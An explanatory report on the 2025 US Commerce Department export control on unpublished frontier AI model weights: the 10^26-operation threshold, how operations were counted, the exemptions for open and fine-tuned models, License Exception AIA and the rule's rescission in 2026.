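# The 2025 US export control on unpublished AI model weights

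## What the rule was and why it reached model weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS controls exports of civilian goods and of "dual-use" goods, which also have military uses. The rule required a license to send abroad the unpublished weights of very large AI models, those trained with 10^26 or more operations, or arithmetic steps. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. The law firm Steptoe, in *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, described the weight control as the first of its kind. Most of the rule concerned the advanced chips that developers use to train and run such models.

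BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and ignore it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the weight control on November 19, 2026.

### Why BIS chose weights

An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. Its developer first designs the arrangement of those operations, called the architecture, and writes it in code. The program's outputs are meaningless until it is trained. During training, the program processes large amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that make the results of some operations count for more than others, until the outputs become useful. The finished weights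 are a very large set of numbers that can be kept in ordinary computer storage.

BIS focused on weights because they are the hardest part of an advanced model to reproduce. Architectures and supporting code are often public, and an engineer may be able to reconstruct secret ones with much less effort than training new weights takes. A rival or thief who has the code still cannot use the model without its weights. The weights of the most advanced models come only from training, which BIS said required thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more.

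Copying weights, on the other hand, costs almost nothing, which is their biggest difference from the goods that export controls usually cover. A smuggler with a crate of chips has only those chips, but someone who steals a weight file can duplicate it without limit and send it anywhere at once, and nobody can call the copies back. BIS pointed to reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips, and argued that the same kind of diversion would do more damage with weights. It gave the example of a terrorist organization that obtains an advanced model's weights and potentially gains permanent access to everything the model can do.

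BIS also controlled weights because a person who holds them can more easily remove a model's safeguards. Most customers of a closed-weight model, one whose weights are unpublished, use it through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model on someone else's machines. Developers typically add technical safeguards to models they serve this way, to help stop them from assisting with, say, a chemical weapon. BIS therefore controlled where the weights were and who held them, and placed no new restriction on API access. Under this rule, a company in a country that could not receive a model's weights could still pay to use the model.

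BIS drew its account of the dangers from assessments elsewhere in the government. In February 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that AI could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support offensive cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. A Department of Homeland Security report of April 2024 reached a similar view on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. These assessments described what AI may make possible. BIS linked the dangers to a particular size of model through a forecast. It wrote that technical experts across the government agreed that models trained with 10^26 operations, which it called the next generation, would significantly lower the barriers to such activities.

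BIS counted operations because it considered the amount of computation a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. It cited a general consensus among researchers that, for a fixed architecture, more computation goes with better performance. The number is also convenient because developers set a "compute budget" before they start training. But the condition about a fixed architecture is important. In the same document, BIS said that closed-weight developers had proprietary algorithms that got more capability out of the same computing resources, and a count of operations misjudges models built that way. BIS acknowledged that better measures might emerge and undertook to consider them.

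BIS saw no point in controlling models below the threshold, because such models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered them too. It expected foreign models to keep improving, so controls on anything behind the frontier would stay ineffective. If that is right, the control could protect any one model only until roughly when someone outside the reach of US law caught up. This fits BIS's stated aim, which was for models to spread in a "structured, staged manner", with time to understand the risks of each generation and develop mitigations before the weights were available everywhere. On this reading, the control was meant to delay the spread of each generation, and its value depended on how long the delay lasted.

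The control did not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also decided that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for now. Open weights let small research groups study safety and defenses against cyberattack, and let small companies build products that the large developers lacked the expertise for. BIS gave the example of foreign-language translation, where many of the leading applications used open-weight models. BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best published model, because nobody has a reason to steal a model weaker than one they can download for free.

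### How an export control works

BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense authorization act. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, describes how the law works. ECRA lets the president regulate exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, and directs the president to do so mainly through the Commerce Department. The department lists controlled items, requires licenses for them, and investigates and punishes violations. Its detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

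The AI Diffusion Rule reflects two aims of the act that can conflict. Congress wanted controls on core technologies that could pose a serious threat to national security. It also declared that national security depends on US leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, and told the executive branch to keep evaluating how export controls affect that leadership. A control that kept American developers from serving customers abroad could reduce a security threat and still weaken US leadership.

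An exporter first checks whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS created a new one, ECCN 4E091, for the weights it wanted to cover. The exporter then checks whether the entry requires a license for the destination. Many controls apply only to certain countries, but 4E091 applied to every destination. If a license is required, the exporter looks for a license exception, which is a standing permission to ship without applying, provided that the exporter meets its conditions. The only exception for covered weights was License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). If no exception fits, the exporter applies for an individual license, and BIS judges the application under a stated review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant shows good reason to grant the license,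 while a "presumption of approval" reverses that default.

BIS described the review policy for weights in two ways. In its overview, it applied a presumption of denial to "every license application", reasoning that a single diversion could be disastrous. In the detailed explanation that follows, it applied a presumption of approval to applications for the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and a presumption of denial to applications for all other destinations.

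The law also has separate terms for the different ways an item can move. If an American developer sends a copy of a model's weights to a data center in Germany, that is an export. If the copy then goes from Germany to Singapore, it is a reexport, a movement from one foreign country to another. If the company in Singapore gives it to another company there, it is an in-country transfer. The law may also treat it as an export if the developer gives a foreign national in its California office access to the weights, even if the file never leaves the United States. This is called a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. A control on weights could therefore affect an AI company's foreign employees as well as its customers.

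### Chips, weights and security conditions

The rule had three working parts: a control on chips, a control on weights, and security conditions for the places that held either.

The rule's largest control by far was on chips. BIS required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, then loosened the requirement for recipients it trusted more. Companies based in the 18 partners could generally buy without a license once they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The existing strict rules did not change for Macau and Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries that include China. Buyers from all other countries could get modest quantities freely and larger quantities up to a national allocation, or could apply to become a "validated end user", a data center company that BIS approves in advance. BIS set the allocations for validated companies from these countries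 to stay about 12 months, "or one generation", behind the size of the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

BIS meant the chip control to limit who could train a frontier model and the weight control to limit who could receive a finished one. Either control alone would have left a gap, since a country that could not buy enough chips might still obtain a model that someone else had trained, and a country that could not obtain the model might train its own if it had the chips. Two provisions linked the controls. Chip buyers using License Exception AIA had to certify that they would not, without permission, rent companies based outside the listed destinations enough computing power to train a 4E091 model. BIS also wrote a new foreign direct product rule, a type of rule that extends US export law to things made abroad with US-controlled technology. It made weights that a foreign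 company trained on the controlled chips subject to US law.

The case for controlling weights depended on the chip controls working. BIS argued that adversaries without the weights could not train their own models because they could not get the thousands of advanced chips required. But BIS also said that chips had already reached adversaries through foreign subsidiaries, and the more chips they obtained, the less withholding the weights would achieve.

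The security conditions applied to weights exported lawfully. BIS did not want to keep every frontier model inside the United States, because it thought American developers might need to build large clusters overseas and store their models there to serve foreign customers well. It also accepted that any export raises the risk of theft, even one to an approved company in an allied country with strong controls of its own. It therefore allowed exports of weights under License Exception AIA to companies based in the listed destinations, including to their facilities in most other countries, if the recipient met specified security standards.

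### Where the rule came from

In October 2022 BIS began to require licenses to export advanced chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. It wanted to keep Chinese military and intelligence services from using AI for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. In October 2023 it extended the controls to more countries and, for certain chips, to companies anywhere in the world with headquarters or a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In 2024 it opened the validated end user route to data centers and, in December, extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI training depends on. These measures addressed particular destinations, where BIS considered even small numbers of chips dangerous. With the 2025 rule, BIS also addressed the risk from large numbers of chips almost anywhere.

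Model weights entered federal policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order supplied the definition of model weights that BIS later quoted. It also set 10^26 operations as the provisional threshold above which developers had to report to the government on their models, including how they protected the weights. This reporting requirement did not restrict where companies could send their weights, but in 2025 BIS attached a license requirement to the same threshold.

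The order also asked for a study of models with widely available weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, published in July 2024. BIS relied on that report when it chose not to control open-weight models, and repeated that the government would keep monitoring them and consider how to respond if the risks grew.

A bipartisan group of House members introduced the ENFORCE Act in May 2024. It would have given BIS explicit authority to control exports of AI systems, but it did not become law. BIS issued the rule under the existing ECRA, after consulting the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies for about a year.

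### Timeline

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It gave companies 120 days from publication to prepare, and a year to meet the conditions on storing weights. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), some permissions were available immediately so that companies able to move quickly could use them.

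BIS announced the rescission in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), which could not amend the regulation. The date for the storage conditions therefore passed with the text still in the regulations. The formal rescission came later and covered most of the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed ECCN 4E091 but kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for chips.

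| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | The rule takes effect |
| January 15, 2025 | The rule appears in the Federal Register |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS announces the rescission and tells its staff not to enforce the rule |
| May 15, 2025 | Original date for compliance with the license requirement |
| January 15, 2026 | Original date for compliance with the storage conditions |
| November 19, 2026 | The formal rescission takes effect and removes ECCN 4E091 |

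## Deciding whether a model's weights were covered

Before sending a model's weights abroad, a developer had to work out whether ECCN 4E091 covered them. The developer had to check whether the weights were published, count the operations, and then see whether an exemption applied. BIS supplemented the 10^26 threshold with three technical notes on counting operations and two notes with exemptions.

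### Published weights

The entry did not cover published weights, however many operations were used to train them. Under the EAR, technology counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, and posting it on a public website is enough. It did not matter who published the weights or in which country. A developer could end the control on its own model by posting the weights publicly. Before then, it would have needed a license to send them privately to a Brazilian company.

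Some releases are harder to classify, because developers often attach license terms to weights that anyone can download. For example, the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models lists the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as open with "restricted use". Weights whose terms limit only commercial use would probably still count as published, because the EAR definition concerns whether recipients can pass them on. A developer that approved each recipient and forbade sharing would have had a much weaker case that its weights were published.

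### Counting the operations

BIS set out the arithmetic for a network with a single layer. Suppose the layer has N weights. To process one piece of training data, the network multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. The training algorithm then works backward through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes another 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and a dataset of D pieces costs:

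operations = 6 × N × D

For a language model, D is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words that the model processes. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 33 trillion tokens comes to 9.9 × 10^25 operations, which is just under the threshold, and another trillion tokens would put the total over it.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. For these, N should be the number of active weights, because the others add no operations for that token. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the model has 1 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active. The active weights give about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. Mistakenly using all the weights would give 9.3 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

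Mixtures of experts also take up chip time that the formula leaves out, for example in sending each token to the right experts. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), models with 32 experts typically needed 1.69 times as many chip hours as matched models with one expert. BIS told developers to count operations "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations", so this overhead apparently did not count toward the total. A developer that estimated its operations from chip hours could therefore have overstated its total.

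The count covered pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large dataset, and any later training, such as fine-tuning on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. It left out the collection and curation of data, so a developer could run another model over billions of web pages to pick out the useful ones without adding to the count. Experiments on other models apparently did not count either. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that AI companies use a lot of computing power to find out which training recipes work best.

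### Synthetic data and other hard cases

BIS treated data generated by another model differently from data that a developer had collected. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single generating model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train the generating model too.

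Generating the data usually adds little to the count, because producing a token does not involve the backward step used in training. A model with 100 billion active weights would use about 2 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the threshold. The generating model's training can add far more. Epoch AI's rough estimates are 6.6 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 6.4 × 10^25 for the earlier GPT-4.5, so neither reaches the threshold alone. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had used unpublished GPT-4.5 output for 11 percent of GPT-5's training, GPT-5's count would have risen to at least 1.3 × 10^26, and the control would have applied. At 9 percent, the count would have stayed at 6.6 × 10^25.

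BIS treated fine-tuned versions and checkpoints (copies saved during training) as a single generating model, so a developer could not stay below 10 percent by dividing the work among near-identical copies. If several unpublished models had supplied the data, the developer added only the operations used to train the largest, and never counted the same operation twice. A developer could avoid adding any of these operations by publishing the synthetic data.

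The rule also covered most distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a more capable one. A company that distilled a covered model into a much smaller one would have produced a second covered model if the outputs accounted for more than 10 percent of the training. A company that distilled someone else's closed model would have had to add the number of operations used to train that model to its own count, and it probably did not know that number. BIS gave no method for estimating it.

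The entry does not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and an algorithm adjusts its weights according to how well the attempts went. The adjustments are clearly training, but the attempts can also use a lot of computing. They are arguably part of the training process, and BIS wanted developers to count every step of that process. But they are also unpublished data generated by a checkpoint of the model, and on that view they would count only above the 10 percent line. A developer close to the threshold would have needed to ask BIS.

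BIS did not address merged models either. A developer can average the weights of several trained models, usually variants of one base model, with almost no further computation. The most sensible approach would be to add up the computation used to train all the original models, counting a shared base only once. Otherwise a company could have merged two models that were each just below the threshold and counted only the small amount of computation used to average them.

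### The allowance for fine-tuning open models

Many companies train an open-weight model further without publishing the new weights. The exclusion for published weights does not cover these models, but BIS exempted them in Note 1 if the additional training stayed within an allowance. The entry sets the allowance at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever is higher. BIS gave the fixed number as 2 × 10^25 in its introduction to the rule, but exporters must follow the text of the regulation.

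On the literal reading, the 25 percent applies to the number in Note 2, which is the number of operations needed to match the best published model, so the allowance grows as open models grow. The percentage would exceed the fixed number of 2.5 × 10^25 only once the Note 2 number passed 10^26. But the entry also has a *Technical* Note 2, where BIS defined "operations". A reader could easily follow the reference there instead and mistakenly conclude that the allowance was a quarter of the operations used to train the original open model.

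For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, the two readings give the same answer. Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained it with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A quarter of that is 9.5 × 10^24, which is less than the fixed allowance of 2.5 × 10^25, so the fixed allowance applies. A company could have added that many operations, about two-thirds of the original training, and kept the exemption.

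The company could in fact have done more training, because a model that lost the exemption was still not controlled until it reached 10^26 operations in total, and Llama 3.1 405B was 6.2 × 10^25 short of that. The fixed allowance could make a difference only for an open model already trained with more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model for which Epoch AI had an estimate, had used about half that, so Note 1 in effect mattered only for open models that did not yet exist.

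Cursor, a company that makes coding software, later trained Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5 further, using more computing than Moonshot had. The vendor Digital Applied (2026) quotes a post by Cursor's Lee Robinson, who wrote that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24 operations, so Cursor would have used about 1.7 × 10^25, which is three times the original training and still within the allowance.

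### The moving floor for closed models

In Note 2, BIS defined its exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one by the number of operations used to train them. The limit was the estimated number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, using the most efficient published methods. "An aggregate of widely used benchmarks" (standard tests) determined which published model was most advanced. Closed models trained with fewer operations than the limit were exempt. BIS added that the limit should not fall as algorithms improved, so that developers could rely on it.

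Suppose that matching the best open model takes 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 is exempt, while one trained with 4 × 10^26 is not. If someone publishes a method that achieves the same result with half the computing, the floor stays at 3 × 10^26. If matching the best open model instead takes only 5 × 10^25 operations, any closed model below that floor is already below 10^26, so Note 2 exempts nothing that the control would otherwise cover.

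In its introduction, BIS described a broader exemption, saying it would not require a license for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". That test and the one in Note 2 give the same result only if models trained with more operations are always more capable. They differ when open developers get good results from little computing, because the Note 2 threshold stays low while the best open model outperforms closed models trained with far more. They also differ for a small model distilled from a covered one, which may be much weaker than the best open model even though its operation count includes the larger model's training.

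To apply Note 2, an exporter could classify the model on its own, relying on guidance from BIS or on a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that studied advanced models. Or it could send BIS a classification request, the ordinary procedure for asking which entry covers an item. BIS referred to the technical opinions conditionally, "should such opinions have been published". The entry did not require either body to publish one, and it is unclear whether either did.

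An official number would have mattered a great deal, because developers could reasonably disagree about which benchmarks to use and which published method was most efficient. Without guidance or an opinion, a developer had nothing to rely on and would have had to ask BIS. A developer could count its own model's operations more easily than an outsider could check the count, because the developer had the training records.

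### Which models passed the threshold

No publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations when BIS issued the rule. A few months earlier, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed no model believed to exceed that number. The first model Epoch AI recorded above it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train Grok-3, which came out after BIS published the rule but before companies had to comply with it.

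Developers rarely publish their counts, so most of Epoch AI's figures are estimates. Where a developer discloses a model's size and dataset, or the chips and time it used, Epoch AI calculates the count from those. Otherwise it may infer the count from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose counts it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, GPT-5 could be on either side of the threshold.

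The list of models above 10^26 is therefore uncertain. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range starting at half the threshold, and a later table of its data has no figure for that model. As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Newer closed models may have used more compute. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates about 10^27 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. The estimate is based on how much computing 300 megawatts of chips could do in three months, and neither company has confirmed it.

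Epoch AI's figures show no open-weight model above the threshold, but they lack estimates for many recent models. The table compares some open and closed models by training operations and score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Release | Weights | Estimated operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
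| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Of these models, only Grok 4 reaches 10^26 operations. Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, scores about the same with roughly one eighty-sixth of the operations. Under the test in BIS's introduction, Grok 4 would have been exempt or nearly exempt by early 2026. But it would have remained controlled under Note 2, because the floor suggested by Kimi K2.5 is far below 10^26.

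The number of covered models was also set to grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, if a frontier model is trained with 10^26 operations, frontier models two years later will use 25 times as many. Epoch AI extrapolated such trends and projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. BIS wanted to control only frontier models, but Note 2 was the entry's only mechanism for raising the threshold.

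### How the floor would work in late 2026

The best open-weight models are now Chinese and close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) compared them on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined benchmark score. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on November 4, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before that release. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

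Under the capability test in BIS's introduction, Kimi's release would have ended the control on every closed model that scored below 337. Developers would have needed licenses only for the newest and strongest models, and an American model would have lost its protection when a Chinese company published a better one. A model like Claude Fable 5.1 would have lost it about two months after release. The protection might have begun before release, since the control did not depend on a model being released, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores sooner with private models.

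Note 2 could well have produced the opposite result. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active. By BIS's formula, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as it used for Kimi K2, to reach 10^26 operations. If the best open models took less than 10^26 operations and others could match them with no more compute, the floor would have been too low to exempt anything, and American developers would still have needed licenses for closed models weaker than ones anybody could download.

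The floor might have been higher than the open developers' own counts suggest, because Note 2 referred to published methods. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe, so someone working only from the published information might need more computing to get the same result. However, reproducing Kimi K2.5 would have to take about 17 times as much computing as its original training to raise the floor above 10^26.

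Distillation might have made a larger difference. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3's scores led to suspicions that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of stronger models. If distillation from a closed model counted as the most efficient published method, BIS's rule on synthetic data could have required adding the closed model's training compute. That alone could have pushed the floor above 10^26 operations, but nobody outside the closed model's developer would have known the correct number.

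The choice of benchmarks would also have affected the result. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but by Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release, while Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind.

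More seriously, widely used benchmarks may not measure the dangers that led BIS to control weights. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored close to the leading closed models on popular benchmarks but that an independent British test found its cyber capabilities far behind theirs. An exemption based on the popular scores could therefore have lifted controls on a closed model that was much better at cyberattacks than any model already published.

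### Whether operations were a good measure

Counting operations had practical advantages over testing capabilities. A developer that has set its compute budget can tell months ahead whether it will need a license. A cloud company can estimate how many operations a customer has run on its chips, but it usually cannot test the customer's model, so BIS needed a measure of computing for its conditions on renting out chips. A developer can also deliberately make a model do badly on a test, but it cannot change how many operations were used to train the model.

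There is evidence that the measure works for similar models. Training operations correlate with benchmark scores closely enough that Epoch AI could infer them from the scores to within a factor of about two. The comparison covered only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family and excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This supports BIS's limited claim about models with a fixed architecture, but it does not show that one number can separate dangerous models from safer ones across companies and years.

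DeepSeek's results challenged the compute threshold in the same month that BIS issued the rule. The Chinese company published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that was about four months behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure. Epoch AI estimates that training the May 2025 version took 4.0 × 10^24 operations, 4 percent of the threshold. The control would not have applied to R1 anyway, because its weights were public. But a company that used similar methods and kept its weights secret could have exported a very capable model without a license.

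According to Transformer, OpenAI would have needed about 10^27 operations to pre-train GPT-5 if it had continued the trend of earlier GPT models, but it used less pre-training than it had for GPT-4.5. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, would have fallen outside the control. Transformer also reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, perhaps because xAI lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements.

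Training compute is an even less reliable measure of what reasoning models can do, because their performance depends partly on how much computing they use for each answer, and the entry counted only training. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in capability, and a user with more chips can get more out of the same stolen weights.

Despite these examples, the threshold would have covered the strongest closed models of 2026, which are well above 10^26 operations if the forum estimate for Claude Mythos is roughly right. It would also have covered many weaker models, and the exemption meant to release those was also based on a count of operations, so it had the same weaknesses. BIS could have started by rewriting Note 2 to match its own introduction and compare capabilities directly, but someone would then have had to test each closed model against the best open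 one, including for the dangerous abilities that popular benchmarks miss.

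## Deciding whether a transfer needed a license

A developer whose model fell under ECCN 4E091 could run it and sell access to it without asking BIS. Before the developer moved the weights, it had to answer four questions:

1. Were the weights subject to US law?
2. Was the move an export, a reexport, an in-country transfer or a deemed export?
3. If so, did License Exception AIA cover it?
4. If not, how would BIS review an application?

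The Bureau of Industry and Security required a license to send covered weights "to all destinations worldwide" (EAR section 742.6(a)(13)). That requirement was simple, but it was harder to tell how far US law reached and who was exempt.

### When US law reached a foreign model

The EAR apply to items in the United States and to American-made items wherever they are, so weights trained in Texas would still be subject to them in Tokyo. For models trained abroad, BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l). It covered weights that met the definition in 4E091 and were produced by "a complete plant or 'major component' of a plant" outside the United States. The plant or component also had to be subject to the EAR and fall under one of several entries for advanced chips and servers.

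BIS uses similar wording in its rule for chips, where "plant" means a factory. For weights, it means a data center, and BIS explained that the chips and servers inside would count as major components. A separate foreign direct product rule covers advanced chips made abroad with US technology, and in January 2025 BIS extended it to chips going anywhere in the world. US law could therefore cover a chip made in Taiwan with US technology, and also weights trained in France using that chip.

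Suppose a French company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia's data center chips near Paris and did not publish the weights. The weights were subject to US law, even if no American had worked on them and the file had never left France. BIS pointed out that this alone did not mean the company needed a license. The company could run the model in France and sell API access abroad. It could also copy the weights to its own data center in Germany under License Exception AIA, if that data center met the storage conditions. But it needed a license from the US government to give the weights to an Indian customer, and the government would probably have refused. If the company published the weights, the control no longer applied.

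An Indian developer in the same position would have had fewer options. It could have run its model at home, but it would have needed a US license to give the weights to another company in India, because License Exception AIA was not available to Indian companies. BIS would have reviewed the license application with a presumption of denial.

BIS also prevented developers from removing a model from US jurisdiction by modifying it. Foreign-made weights stayed covered after fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights with less precision to shrink the file), even if the developer did that work on chips that were not subject to US law.

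The control would not have applied to a model trained abroad entirely on chips that were not subject to US law. BIS thought nobody could train a covered model without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. The status of older chips is less clear. Before 2025, the foreign direct product rule for chips applied only to certain groups of countries and excluded many allies. A French company whose chips had come straight from Taiwan in 2023 could have argued that they were never subject to US law. BIS set no cutoff date to settle the question.

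### What counted as an export

A company exports its weights when it sends them to its own office abroad, even though it still owns them. Under section 734.18 of the EAR, however, storing technology abroad with end-to-end encryption is not in itself an export, provided that the company meets certain technical standards and avoids places such as China and Russia. This exception might have covered an encrypted backup, but it would not have covered a data center that ran the model, because running a model requires decrypting its weights.

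The deemed-export rule raised a different problem, since American labs employ many foreign researchers. If an American lab in California gives a Chinese national on a work visa access to its weight files, the law treats this as an export to China. If she has a green card, there is no deemed export, because the EAR do not treat her as a foreign person.

The lab still would not have needed a license in most cases. BIS exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed destination, whatever the employee's nationality. The exemption also applied to deemed reexports, so a French lab could have given a Chinese employee in Paris access to covered weights without a license.

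The exemption had limits. An intern, a visiting academic or a short-term contractor might not have counted as a permanent regular employee. An Indian company could not use the exemption for staff at its own California office, but a subsidiary of that company headquartered in California apparently could, because a headquarters in a listed destination was enough. BIS separately controlled 4E091 for anti-terrorism reasons, with license requirements for Iran, Syria and North Korea, and did not mention that control in the exemption. A lab would have been wise to ask BIS before giving an Iranian employee access.

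### Who could use License Exception AIA

License Exception AIA allowed a company to send weights abroad without applying to BIS. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the terms as they stood in August 2026. The recipient had to meet three conditions:

- It had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent had its headquarters, in a listed destination.
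- It was located outside Macau and Country Group D:5.
- It would store the weights in a facility that met specified security standards.

An American lab could have used the exception to copy its weights to its own data center in London, because its headquarters are in the United States and the United Kingdom is not in D:5. The lab would have had to keep records but not tell BIS about the copy. BIS required certifications for chips sent under the exception, and reports for large quantities, but it required neither for weights.

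It is less certain that the London data center had to meet the security standards. In explaining the rule, BIS described the standards as protection for models stored in "destinations that pose heightened risks of diversion", and London hardly fits that description. But the regulation's general permission for listed destinations covers only chips and their associated software and technology. The regulation authorizes weights in a separate paragraph, which includes the storage condition. The lab would have had to assume that the condition applied.

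A US-owned data center in the Gulf would usually have qualified on the same terms. The law firm Thompson Hine lists Iran and Iraq in D:5, but not the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. An American company could therefore have sent weights to its own data center in Abu Dhabi if the building and staff met the standards. If the data center belonged to a joint venture with an Emirati fund, whether it qualified could have depended on which partner counted as the ultimate parent.

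A customer headquartered in India could not have received weights under License Exception AIA, even at a data center in London, because it would still have been an Indian company. The developer could have applied for a license, but BIS would have presumed denial. Alternatively, the developer, as an American company, could have used the exception to put the weights in its own data center in Mumbai and served the customer from there.

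The Indian case shows that the nationality of the company holding the weights mattered more than the country they were in. An American company could have stored covered weights in over a hundred countries, while an Indian company would have needed an individual license to hold them even in the United Kingdom. This distinction made sense if the main danger was that a recipient would misuse the weights or pass them on. It did less to prevent theft, since thieves can break into an American data center too, and BIS relied on the storage conditions to address that risk.

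### How BIS would have reviewed an application

The preamble, which explains the regulation, contains two conflicting review policies. Under one, BIS would presume denial for every application, and under the other, it would presume approval for the listed destinations. The regulation itself contains a third policy, in section 742.6(b)(14), under which BIS would presume denial only for end users that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed destinations. The section did not specify a policy for other end users.

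Law firms also described the policy differently. Morrison Foerster told clients in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* that BIS would review licenses for covered weights with a presumption of denial, without limiting this to particular applicants. Hogan Lovells, in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, limited the presumption to end users with a headquarters or parent outside the listed destinations, as the regulation does.

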